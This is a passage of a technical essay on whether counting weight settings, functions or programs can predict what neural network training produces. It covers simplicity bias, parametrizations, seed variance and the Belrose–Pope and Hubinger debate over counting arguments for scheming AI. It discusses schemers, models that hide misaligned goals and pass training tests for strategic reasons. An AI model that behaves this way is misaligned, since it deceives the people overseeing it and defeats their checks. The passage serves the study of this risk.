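Many useful parametrizations do not meet this condition. The inverse of *w* = *u*² is a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero. If the best value of *w* is zero and the loss is *w*², then λ is 1/2 in terms of *w* and 1/4 in terms of *u*, where the loss is *u*⁴. Lau and colleagues built a more striking example with one weight between 0 and 1:

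*f*(*x*, *w*) = *w*⁸·*f*₁(*x*) + (1 − *w*⁸)·*f*₂(*x*)

Here *f*₁ is a simple function that returns its input, and *f*₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has a coefficient of 1/2 and the table has 1/16, so the model favours the table. If the weight were *w*⁸ instead of *w*, both coefficients would be 1/2. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived, and suggest that the weights of a real network are more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They leave open whether the coefficient depends less on the model in real networks.

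Even where λ is stable, it gives only the rate at which a region's volume shrinks with ε. Two regions with volumes of 1,000·√ε and 0.001·√ε have the same λ, but the first is a million times larger. A smaller λ guarantees a larger volume only when ε is small enough. For example, 0.001·ε^(1/4) is larger than ε^(1/2) only when ε is below 10^-12. Scherlis and Belrose want to compare unrelated networks at realistic tolerances, so they estimate the volume itself.

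The coefficient can also depend on the prior. A smooth prior that is positive everywhere does not affect it, but according to *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), a prior with zero density at the singular settings, such as the Jeffreys prior, can raise it above half the number of weights. The theory's theorems concern Bayesian learning, which weights every setting by its prior probability and its fit to the data. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the same geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

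### Why the coordinates matter to training

Someone who thinks that fixing the architecture and training run gives a well-defined measure can reply that the measure doesn't have to be coordinate-free. Engineers fix the coordinates when they write the training program, and gradient descent gives different results in different coordinates.

If the program stores *u* and computes *w* = *g*(*u*), a small step of gradient descent changes *w* by about

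−(step size) × *g*′(*u*)² × (rate of change of the loss with *w*).

The factor *g*′(*u*)² would be absent if the program stored *w* directly. Kristiadi and colleagues trace it to the unstated metric, the rule for measuring distance between parameter settings. Ordinary gradient descent uses Euclidean distance in whichever numbers are stored, so storing different numbers changes the metric.

A network with two weights can illustrate how the choice of coordinates affects the outcome of training. Its output is *a*·*x*₁ + *b*·*x*₂, and it is trained on a single example with inputs 2 and 1 and a desired output of 2. Every pair (*a*, *b*) on the line 2*a* + *b* = 2 fits this example perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from *a* = *b* = 0, always changes *a* by twice as much as *b*, so it moves in a straight line and stops at (0.8, 0.4), the solution closest to the start.

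The program could instead store *u* and *v*, with *a* = *u*² and *b* = *v*², and start both at the same tiny value. The gradients for *u* and *v* are then proportional to 2*u* and *v*. In relative terms, *u* grows twice as fast, so by the time *v* has grown tenfold, *u* has grown a hundredfold. If both start at 0.01 and the steps are small, training ends with (*a*, *b*) near (0.995, 0.010). As the starting value shrinks, the result approaches (1, 0). The two trained networks agree on the training example, but when the inputs are 0 and 1, the first outputs 0.4 and the second about 0.01.

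So the choice of coordinates is part of what causes the outcome. A training run has a definite set of numbers that the software updates, whereas a question about "a random function" gives no reason to regard *u* as more natural than *w*. An engineer who switches from *a* and *b* to *u* and *v* has built a different process, and we should expect it to have a different outcome distribution.

The result also depends on the starting values and the optimizer. If *u* starts at 0.0001 and *v* at 0.01, the same squared coordinates lead to about (0.61, 0.78). Natural gradient descent, which uses the Fisher information to adjust each step, follows the same path in any coordinates, but only in the limit of very small steps.

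### Standard and maximal-update parametrization

Engineers face a practical version of this choice when they train large networks. In the standard parametrization, the typical size of a starting weight depends on how many inputs its unit has, and all layers share one step size. The maximal-update parametrization sets each layer's starting weight sizes and step size according to the network's width, so that every layer keeps learning at a useful rate as the network gets wider. Engineers use it mainly because they can tune the step size on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one.

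A simplified network with 10,000 hidden units shows the difference. Unit *i* multiplies the input by *w*ᵢ, and the output layer multiplies each result by *a*ᵢ and adds up the products. Each *w*ᵢ starts with a typical size of 1, the input is 1, and the initial output is off by 1. The loss is half the squared error.

In the standard parametrization, each *a*ᵢ starts at a typical size of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The output sums the effects of 10,000 changes, so the shared step size has to be tiny. A step size of 0.00001 removes about a tenth of the error in one step but changes a typical *w*ᵢ by only 0.0000001. Nearly all the learning therefore happens in the output layer, and the first layer stays very close to its random starting values.

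In the maximal-update parametrization, each *a*ᵢ starts at a typical size of 1/10,000. The output layer can keep the step size of 0.00001, while the first layer uses a step size of 1,000. A typical *w*ᵢ then changes by 0.1 in the first step, and the two layers contribute equally to reducing the error. Both networks have the same architecture and can represent the same functions, but only the second learns new features of the input instead of recombining random ones.

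With plain gradient descent, giving each layer its own step size is equivalent to changing coordinates. Writing a weight as *w* = *c*·*u* and training *u* multiplies each step in *w* by *c*². With a suitable *c* for each layer, one shared step size therefore gives the same training, provided that *w* starts at the same values.

Kristiadi and colleagues argue that the term "parametrization" is misleading here, because the standard parametrization and another that theorists use for very wide networks are different models with different hyperparameters and priors, rather than one model in two coordinate systems. They apply the same argument to other so-called parametrizations. On this view, specifying an architecture for the purpose of measuring goals requires stating not only the wiring diagram but also how each layer scales its parameters, how large they are at the start, and how far each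 training step moves them.

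## Counting weights, functions or programs

If there are finitely many inputs and outputs, counting functions instead of weight settings gives a well-defined measure, but one that makes very poor predictions about trained networks. Each function is a table with one output for every input, so there are finitely many tables, and each can be given an equal share. This measure doesn't depend on number formats or coordinates, as any count of weight settings does, because a function is the same whatever weights compute it.

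### Many settings for one function

*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each weight setting to the function it computes. The map is many-to-one. For example, rescaling a ReLU's weights or reordering the hidden units can change the setting without changing the function. If two units in the same layer trade all their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds the same contributions in a different order and gets the same total. A layer of 40 units has 40! orderings, or about 8 × 10^47, so in a network with two such layers up to 7 × 10^95 settings compute the same function.

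Reordering a network's units does little to favour one function over another, because it multiplies the number of weight settings for nearly every function by the same factor. Some functions have more settings than others because they leave more weights free to vary. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function.

A probability distribution over weight settings gives each function *f* a probability:

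*P*(*f*) = the probability that randomly drawn weights compute *f*.

This is the volume of the region of weight settings that compute *f*. It can differ enormously from an equal share for each function.

### Eighteen settings and twelve functions

For example, a single unit might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above 0 and 0 otherwise. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ can each be −1, 0 or 1, and *b* can be −1/2 or 1/2, the unit has 18 possible settings. There are four combinations of input values, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible functions from inputs to outputs.

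The unit can compute 12 of the 16 functions. Four settings always output 1, four always output 0, and each of the other ten computes a function that no other setting computes. The four missing functions are "both inputs are 1", "not both inputs are 1", "the inputs are equal" and "the inputs differ". Other values of *b* would add the first two, but no weights would let a single unit compute the last two.

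Now suppose training requires an output of 1 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Four of the 16 functions fit:

| Function | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always output 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Output 1 except for (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output 1 except for (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 1 only if the inputs are equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Always output 1" has a share of 4/6 if we count settings, 1/3 if we count the functions the unit can represent, and 1/4 if we count all functions. The probability of an output of 1 on the untested input (0, 1) also changes, from 5/6 by settings to 2/3 by representable functions and 1/2 by all functions.

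That last figure was also 1/2 before training. When every table of outputs is equally likely, the entries are independent of each other, so learning some of them gives no information about the rest. A learner that drew uniformly from the functions that fit its training data would guess at random on every new input.

When we count settings, the result again depends on which values the weights can take. If *b* can also be −3/2 or 3/2, there are 36 settings, and the share of fitting settings that compute "always output 1" rises from 67% to 86%. That function is still 1/3 of the representable functions that fit.

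### The four-digit addition parody

Belrose and Pope applied a count of functions to a real learning problem in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They parodied the strict counting argument for schemers by replacing the schemers with networks that memorize. A network that generalizes has to compute something fairly specific on new inputs, while one that only memorizes its training data can do almost anything on them. By the parody's reasoning, there are "more" memorizing networks, so we should expect training to produce one.

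The example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every problem is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

About 10^430,096,561 mappings answer all 992 training problems correctly. A mapping drawn uniformly from these would get about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, or 0.005%. Belrose and Pope report that the share with more than 50% accuracy on new problems was too small for their software to compute. An estimate using logarithms is about one in 10^185,000,000. Real networks do generalize on this task, so the uniform count is a very poor predictor of what training produces.

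A network's size limits which functions it can represent. Specifying one of the addition mappings takes about 179 megabytes, so a network with fewer than 89 million 16-bit weights has fewer settings than there are mappings, and can represent only a tiny fraction of them. But networks can still represent some bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to generalize badly, producing networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on the test data. At least in that case, an inability to represent bad functions cannot explain why networks normally generalize. The experiments do not count the bad functions, so their exact share among the functions a network can represent remains unknown.

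The effect of network width is further evidence against counting functions uniformly. A wider network can represent more functions, most of which generalize poorly, so if every function were equally likely, widening a network should make it generalize worse. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse, as long as engineers use the maximal-update parametrization.

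The parody refutes the assumption that training draws uniformly from the functions that fit, but not every argument that starts by counting possibilities. Counting settings can favour generalization, as it did in the 18-setting example.

### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured *P*(*f*) for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to 10 billion weight settings at random, without training the networks, and recorded how often each function came up.

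Some functions came up repeatedly in the 10 billion draws. If all the functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice would be about one in 7 quintillion. When the functions were ranked by frequency, the probability of the function at rank *r* closely followed the formula 1/(88.7 × *r*), which gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. Extending that formula to all 2^128 functions gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolation, because a sample of 10 billion is too small to measure a probability of 10^-40.

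The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of 128 outputs. Two other measures, the length of the shortest logical formula for a function and the sensitivity of its output to changes in the input, gave similar results. The measures do not agree perfectly, so the claim that random networks favour simple functions is slightly vague, but *P*(*f*) does not depend on any measure of simplicity.

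This experiment could not show that the bias causes good generalization, because the bias hardly changed when the researchers drew the weights from other distributions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) managed to vary the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They kept the seven inputs but used ten layers of 40 units and a different activation function, tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the starting weights of such a network come from a wide enough bell curve, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the outputs become chaotic. Raising the curve's standard deviation from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions.

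The researchers then trained each kind of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner built to pick uniformly among them did no better than chance. Networks with narrow starting distributions generalized far better than those with wide ones when the target function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only because the patterns we ask networks to learn tend to be simple.

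The bias also has to be strong enough to outweigh the greater number of complex functions. There are about 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^−*K*, every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this pattern at a standard deviation of 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−*K*/2), the functions of complexity 100 are together 2^25, or about 34 million, times as likely as those of complexity 50. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that random weights nearly always produced a complex one.

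An earlier version of the paper, also called *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), includes a proof that *P*(*f*) becomes uniform in the fully chaotic limit. So the uniform count over functions describes a possible network, but one that would be useless for learning.

Mingard and colleagues saw the same trend in larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks with more layers or a wider distribution of starting weights generalized worse. These networks were too big for a full calculation but still much simpler than modern language models. The researchers expect that biases from the training process itself explain much of the recent progress in those models.

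For transformers, counting functions and measuring weights can give very different results. In some Boolean functions, every input has at least one bit that changes the output when flipped. If every function of *n* bits were equally likely, about 37% would have this property when *n* is large. But *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for sufficiently long inputs, the transformer weights that compute such functions have a total probability of zero. One of these functions is FIRST, which returns the first bit. Transformers still learn FIRST at practical input lengths, so a theorem about very long inputs can mislead us about actual networks.

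*P*(*f*) depends on the architecture as well as the starting distribution. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that the preference for simple functions comes largely from design choices, especially the activation function. Mingard and colleagues found that widening the starting distribution of ReLU networks barely changed the bias. The measure is still well defined, because the setup determines a probability for each function. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) likewise calls simplicity bias "a well-defined property of the learning setup". But we cannot say how probable a function is for neural networks in general.

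### Hubinger's count of programs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that their parody counts the wrong things. In his view, a sound counting argument counts programs, and many programs compute the same function.

Hubinger gave the example of data points that lie on a straight line. By the parody's reasoning, there is only one way to continue the line but endless ways to memorize the points and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. Hubinger answered that there are also a huge number of ways to implement the line, because different programs can calculate it by different methods, and each program can be padded in endless ways with code that doesn't change its output.

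The same reasoning reverses the prediction about addition. Suppose programs are strings of *L* bits, all equally likely, and the machine ignores everything after the working code. If the working code takes *s* bits, the other *L* − *s* bits can be anything, so 2^(*L* − *s*) strings contain that code, which is a fraction 2^−*s* of all strings. Suppose a program for addition takes 1,000 bits.

A program that memorizes needs a lookup table with an entry of about 14.3 bits for each of the 100 million problems. Training fixes only 992 of these entries, so many tables fit the training data. The other entries don't affect the combined share of these tables, because each extra bit halves the share of a table and doubles the number of tables. The memorizing programs together have a share of about 2^−14,173, or less once we include the code that reads the table. Addition is therefore at least 2^13,173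 times as likely as pure memorization.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, commented on the essay that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A program that leaves its goal blank, to be filled by whatever bits come next, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and it stands for many programs with different goals. On this view, a counting argument for scheming can survive the parody, because addition is likely only insofar as it leaves many bits free, and a schemer's goal might leave many bits free too.

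Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity sets the probabilities. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. The number of alternatives matters only after we have given each one a probability. Counting programs does provide those probabilities, but they depend on the machine that runs the programs, which somebody has to choose.

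### The universal prior and its machine

The best-known measure over programs is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It uses a universal machine *U*, which can run any program, and feeds it random bits. For a string of output *x*, the prior is

λ(*x*) = the sum of 2^−length(*p*) over the programs *p* that make *U* print *x* first,

where each *p* stops at the bit that completes *x*. A string scores highly if a short program prints it or if many programs do.

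*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) explains why this prior does not settle which strings are simple. After a long run of zeros, we want to predict another zero. In an ordinary programming language, "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then print ones forever", but on some universal machines the second program is shorter. Neth calls these machines "gruesome" and the ordinary kind "natural". Using the prior for a gruesome machine can lead us to predict a one after ten zeros, and the theory does not specify which machine to use.

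Defenders point out that any universal machine can imitate any other if its program begins with a translator. Changing machines therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of the shortest program. But a 100-bit translator allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Carlsmith notes that discussions of simplicity often ignore this added length, and he is not sure when that is safe.

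Carlsmith's own estimate suggests that it isn't safe for goals. He imagined a model with 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. Each concept could be given its own 50-bit label, so he estimated that using the simplest possible schemer's goal instead of an average one would save about 50 bits at most. In a count of programs, 50 bits is a factor of about 10^15, but a change of machine could create or remove a difference of that size.

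A second defence is that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Neth accepts the theorem behind this defence, that the predictions of different universal priors almost certainly converge. However, no computer can calculate a universal prior, and the computable approximations do not always converge, so a defender has to give up either convergence or any practical use of the prior. Convergence would not help much with the question of scheming anyway, because the disagreement is about behaviour in situations that training does not include.

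The lack of computability is unavoidable, because no computable prediction method can learn every computable pattern. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a simple version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can generate this sequence, but the method never learns to predict it. Every real learning method, including a neural network, therefore has a bias that suits some patterns and not others.

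The universal prior also needs a correction before it is a probability distribution. Some programs print *x* and then run forever without printing anything else, so λ(*x*) can exceed the sum of λ(*x*0) and λ(*x*1), its values for the two possible continuations. Neth describes two corrections, which define different measures: rescaling the values, or treating the missing probability as the chance that the string ends.

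### Fixed circuits and free programs

Belrose argued against Hubinger that training adjusts the weights of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs or circuits of different lengths. We therefore can't draw conclusions about neural networks from results about the universal prior unless someone shows that the two have similar biases.

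Hubinger answered that he had used program length because it is easy to reason about, and that one can restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size. Capping the length is easy, as the *L*-bit strings above show, but the count still depends on the choice of machine. A program of capped length can also loop indefinitely, while a basic feedforward network performs the same number of steps for every input.

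One way to remove the choice of machine is to treat the architecture as the machine and the weights as its program. The 18-setting unit is then a tiny machine with 18 programs. It is not universal, but nobody has to pick it from an infinite family, because it is the machine that training uses. In a related proposal, Carlsmith prefers to ask how many of the network's parameters an algorithm takes up, rather than how long the algorithm would be if someone rewrote it in a language such as Python. He leaves open exactly how to measure this.

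Hubinger and Belrose both reject a uniform count over functions. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over a network's actual parameter space, but that we don't understand that space well enough to do so. Belrose accepted the distribution of starting weights as the right measure, though she would not call the result a counting argument, because it does not rely on the principle of indifference. She also said that the claim that schemers occupy more of the parameter space than non-schemers is empirical and could easily be false. Neither offered a calculation that would settle whether it is true.

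They still disagree about what to believe in the meantime. Hubinger thinks program counts capture some important facts about how networks generalize, while Belrose disregards the counts entirely.

A similar exchange followed *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026). A commenter imagined an enormous transformer and every possible assignment of floating-point numbers to its weights, and argued that only a vanishing fraction of the superintelligent networks among them would be friendly. The post's author thought this a more reasonable starting point than counting abstract programs, but replied, as Carlsmith had with car parts, that hardly any of the DNA sequences that produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times.

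## The probabilities a training process produces

A training process gives every possible network a probability, so nobody has to decide whether to count weights, functions or programs. The software draws starting weights from a known distribution and changes them by a fixed procedure, which produces some networks often, some rarely and most never. The space of all minds lacks a measure, and this distribution over trained networks is the best candidate for one.

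### From seeds to trained networks

Let *T* be the whole training process, including the architecture, the data, the update rule, the step sizes and the point at which training stops. From a seed *s*, the process arrives at one final weight setting, *T*(*s*). If *p*(*s*) is the probability of using seed *s*, the probability that training ends in some set *A* of weight settings is

*P*(*A*) = the sum of *p*(*s*) over all seeds *s* for which *T*(*s*) is in *A*.

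Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, also assume that an architecture and an optimization process together induce a distribution over parameters. They treat each new seed as one draw from that distribution.

Take a network with a single weight *w* and the loss (*w* + 1)²(*w* − 2)². The loss is zero at −1 and 2, and it peaks between them at 1/2. With small steps, gradient descent moves downhill, so a run ends at 2 if its weight starts above 1/2 and at −1 if it starts below. If the starting weights come from a standard bell curve, 31% of runs end at 2. If the bell curve is a tenth as wide, only about 3 in 10 million do.

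Every seed leads to exactly one outcome, provided that a run that breaks down also counts as an outcome. The total probability is therefore 1, and the probabilities of non-overlapping sets of outcomes add up.

The calculation also doesn't use the principle of indifference. Both solutions fit perfectly, so that principle would give each a probability of 50%. The 31% comes from the starting distribution and the position of the hump. People do usually treat all seeds as equally likely, but they do so because programmers build random number generators to make the starting weights, taken over many seeds, follow the intended bell curve. Norton gives the same kind of reason for dice.

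Describing the results in different coordinates makes no difference either. If we record the cube of the weight, the solutions are at −1 and 8, the hump is at 1/8, and the same 31% of runs end at 8. This holds only while the training process stays the same. A program that trains different numbers can reach different solutions, as the network that stored *u* and *v* did.

### Fixed seeds and hardware noise

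If we fix the seed as well, the sum has at most one term, and every set of outcomes has a probability of 0 or 1. So anyone who says that a training run has a 10% chance of producing a certain goal has to specify what varies, which could be the starting weights, the order of the data, or both.

On real hardware, even a fixed seed may not determine the outcome. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, run thousands of calculations in parallel and may add the results in a different order each time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 training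 runs of a small network using such operations produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

These rounding differences are tiny, but training amplifies them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, training a small image classifier 100 times for each. When only the starting weights varied, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, and two networks disagreed on 10.7% of the test images on average. When only the GPU's rounding noise varied, the figures were 0.22 points and 10.5%. Changing one starting weight to the next value a 32-bit float can store had nearly the same effect. In one such pair, the two networks' accuracies were ten points apart after three passes through the data, though both finished near 90%.

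So in that experiment it hardly mattered which source of randomness varied. The result may also explain why nobody can work out the outcome distribution of a real network from its architecture. The one-weight example has a single boundary, at 1/2, and all starting points on the same side of it end in the same place. In a real network, two starting points that differ by one bit can lead to noticeably different functions, and the only known way to find out which function a seed produces is to run the training.

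It is less clear how long this sensitivity lasts. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect faded rapidly as training went on. Summers and Dinneen kept the first 50 of 500 passes through the data identical and still got almost the full spread of accuracies. The two results are hard to compare because Kwok and colleagues measured the distance between the networks' weights and internal representations instead of the spread of their accuracies.

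Engineers can remove the rounding noise by forcing the additions into a fixed order, which slowed the arithmetic by about 15% in Summers and Dinneen's case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that a large language model's developers made its training deterministic with minimal overhead, partly to make faults easier to trace. However, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that such controls work only within one type of GPU. Different types divide up the arithmetic differently, and the resulting models can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions. A complete description of a training process therefore has to name the hardware or treat the rounding noise as another random input.

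### One recipe, many seeds

We can't calculate the outcome distribution, so we have to sample it by training the same model repeatedly. In an early example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) further trained BERT, a pretrained language model, in 100 separate runs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added output layer.

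On new sentences like those in the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that a model would get wrong if it only compared the words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The training data had largely fixed the models' behaviour on sentences like those they were trained on, but their behaviour on the swapped pairs depended heavily on the seed.

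In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the wrong rule fits the training data better. A structural conflict should produce the same defect with every random seed, whereas the defects caused by underspecification vary from seed to seed. They found evidence of underspecification in every application they tested, including medical imaging and predictions from health records. Applied to goals, the distinction is between a training process that nearly always produces the wrong goal and one that does so for only a few seeds.

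*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 runs of language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Both the starting weights and the data order changed with the seed. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

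Two of the 50 runs, both among the ten runs of the largest model, were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in the loss and poor final scores. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%, so the probability of even this fairly common event is very uncertain. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which used an ordinary language model training recipe, three of eight seeds ended up clearly worse at predicting text than the other five.

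Developers would usually discard such runs, which changes the distribution that matters. Among the networks that pass a quality check, the probability of some property is *P*(property and pass) / *P*(pass). Discarding failures makes a property more common if networks with that property are more likely to pass. A schemer by definition performs well in training, so a check on performance would not remove it.

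Larger models may vary less from seed to seed. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the next-word predictions of five of the PolyPythias seeds at each model size. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then less alike as they began to use context. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of common words agreed well across seeds, but predictions of rare words agreed less at the end of training than at the beginning. Models that differ little on ordinary text can therefore still differ widely in unusual situations.

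An average over seeds can also mislead, because outcomes sometimes fall into separate clusters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer numbers and a group that did badly.

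Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split in a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. They gave its final attention layer and its output layer new random weights 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 models scored close to 0% because they never learned the answer format. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. With a model three times the size, no group stayed near zero even at 10%. So the probability of learning a skill can change gradually with the data and the size of the model, even though each trained model either learns it or doesn't. If goals behave like this, we can learn little from one run about how often the other kind of outcome occurs.

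### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose a fraction *p* of seeds lead to a bad outcome. The probability of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves open at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large:

| Runs with no bad outcome | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
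| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A sample of 100 runs, like that of McCoy and colleagues, could thus miss an outcome that occurs once in 40 runs, and a sample of ten could miss one that occurs once in five. McCoy and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rare outcome did occur. Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables, and most failed to generalize to new combinations, but a small number generalized well.

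The 95% means that if the true rate *p* were 3% or more, at least 95% of such samples would contain a bad outcome. This is different from a 95% probability that *p* is below 3%, which would require a prior distribution over *p*. Choosing a uniform prior because we know nothing about *p* would reintroduce the principle of indifference.

The bound also assumes that our tests detect every bad outcome. If they catch only one bad network in ten, the rate of bad networks could still be about 30% even when all 100 networks in a sample pass. Schemers are especially hard to detect, because a model that behaves well for strategic reasons may also pass the tests. Tests can also show differences between models that aren't real. Van der Wal and colleagues found that gender bias scores varied widely across seeds, and they attributed this to unreliable benchmarks.

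For the largest models, even 100 runs are too expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of computing costs, and Zhao and colleagues replaced only the top of their pretrained model for the same reason. Stopping bad runs early would save money, but van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict a run's final performance from statistics of its weights until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete.

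Repeating only the last stage of training takes much less compute. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of further training for each of two sizes of BERT. If none of 1,000 runs showed a given disposition, that would bound its probability at 0.3%, but only for the final stage. All 1,000 runs begin from the same pretrained weights, so if one pretraining seed in 50 gave a network a bad disposition that further training could not remove, the sample would most likely not show it. The estimated standard deviation between runs in accuracy on new data was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller BERT and 2.08 for the larger, so a sample from one model is a poor substitute for a sample from another.

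### Whether this is still a counting argument

Belrose would not call reasoning from the initialization distribution a counting argument, but allowed that this might be a matter of terminology. She contrasted it with reasoning from plain volume, which treats equal regions of weight space as equally likely because nothing favours any of them, whereas the initialization distribution is a fact about the software. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* took the opposite view, saying that one can still count when some possibilities are likelier than others, by multiplying each number by the relevant probability.

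When seeds are equally likely, *P*(*A*) is the number of seeds that lead into *A* divided by the total number of seeds, so counting seeds is a sound way to find it. The strict argument for schemers has a problem because it relies on counting goals, and nobody has built a process that draws goals with equal probability.

Hubinger said that the counting arguments he likes had always been about parametrizations (the different ways of implementing a function) rather than functions. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, did not see how that was possible, since Hubinger also thinks the space of weights is too poorly understood to count effectively. Hubinger explained that he usually reasons with the most realistic substitute he can handle, such as a measure that favours small circuits or fast programs.

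Turner argued that a repaired counting argument would have to compare the volume of weight settings that lead to scheming with the volume of those that don't, allowing for the many ways a network can implement the same function. Nobody knows these volumes. Turner thought that anyone who understood networks well enough to predict the volumes could probably make fundamental contributions to the theory of generalization. Even then, volume would only be a proxy for the distribution of training outcomes, which also depends on where training moves the weights. He concluded that counting arguments provide almost no evidence for scheming, but did not claim to have ruled it out.

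Some defenders of counting arguments also think the outcome depends mostly on training. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* put the chance that a superintelligent network with random weights is friendly at 1 in 10^9999, then raised it to about 20% after pretraining and perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter made up these figures to illustrate that estimating the chance is almost entirely a matter of finding out how training changes the distribution.

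The video game CoinRun shows how large such a change can be. The agent had learned to run to the end of the level, but a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that putting the coin in random places in only a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make it go for the coin instead. It learned this even though an astronomical number of strange rules would have fitted the altered training data equally well.

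## Whether volume predicts what training finds

Nobody can calculate the outcome distribution of a real training process, so people who argue about what training will produce often reason about volume instead. Volume depends only on the architecture, the distribution the random weights are drawn from, and the data the network has to fit. According to the volume hypothesis, training finds networks that generalize well because they fill most of the volume of networks that fit the training data. If training does land in each region about as often as its volume suggests, we can use volume in place of the outcome distribution over goals. Otherwise, we would learn little from even a reliable figure for the volume of schemers.

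### Guess and check

For one learning method, volume gives exactly the right answer. Guess and check draws a complete weight setting at random, tests it on the training data, throws it away unless it fits, and repeats until one does. If *F* is the set of settings that fit, the probability of ending in some part *A* of *F* is

*P*(*A*) = (volume of *A*) / (volume of *F*).

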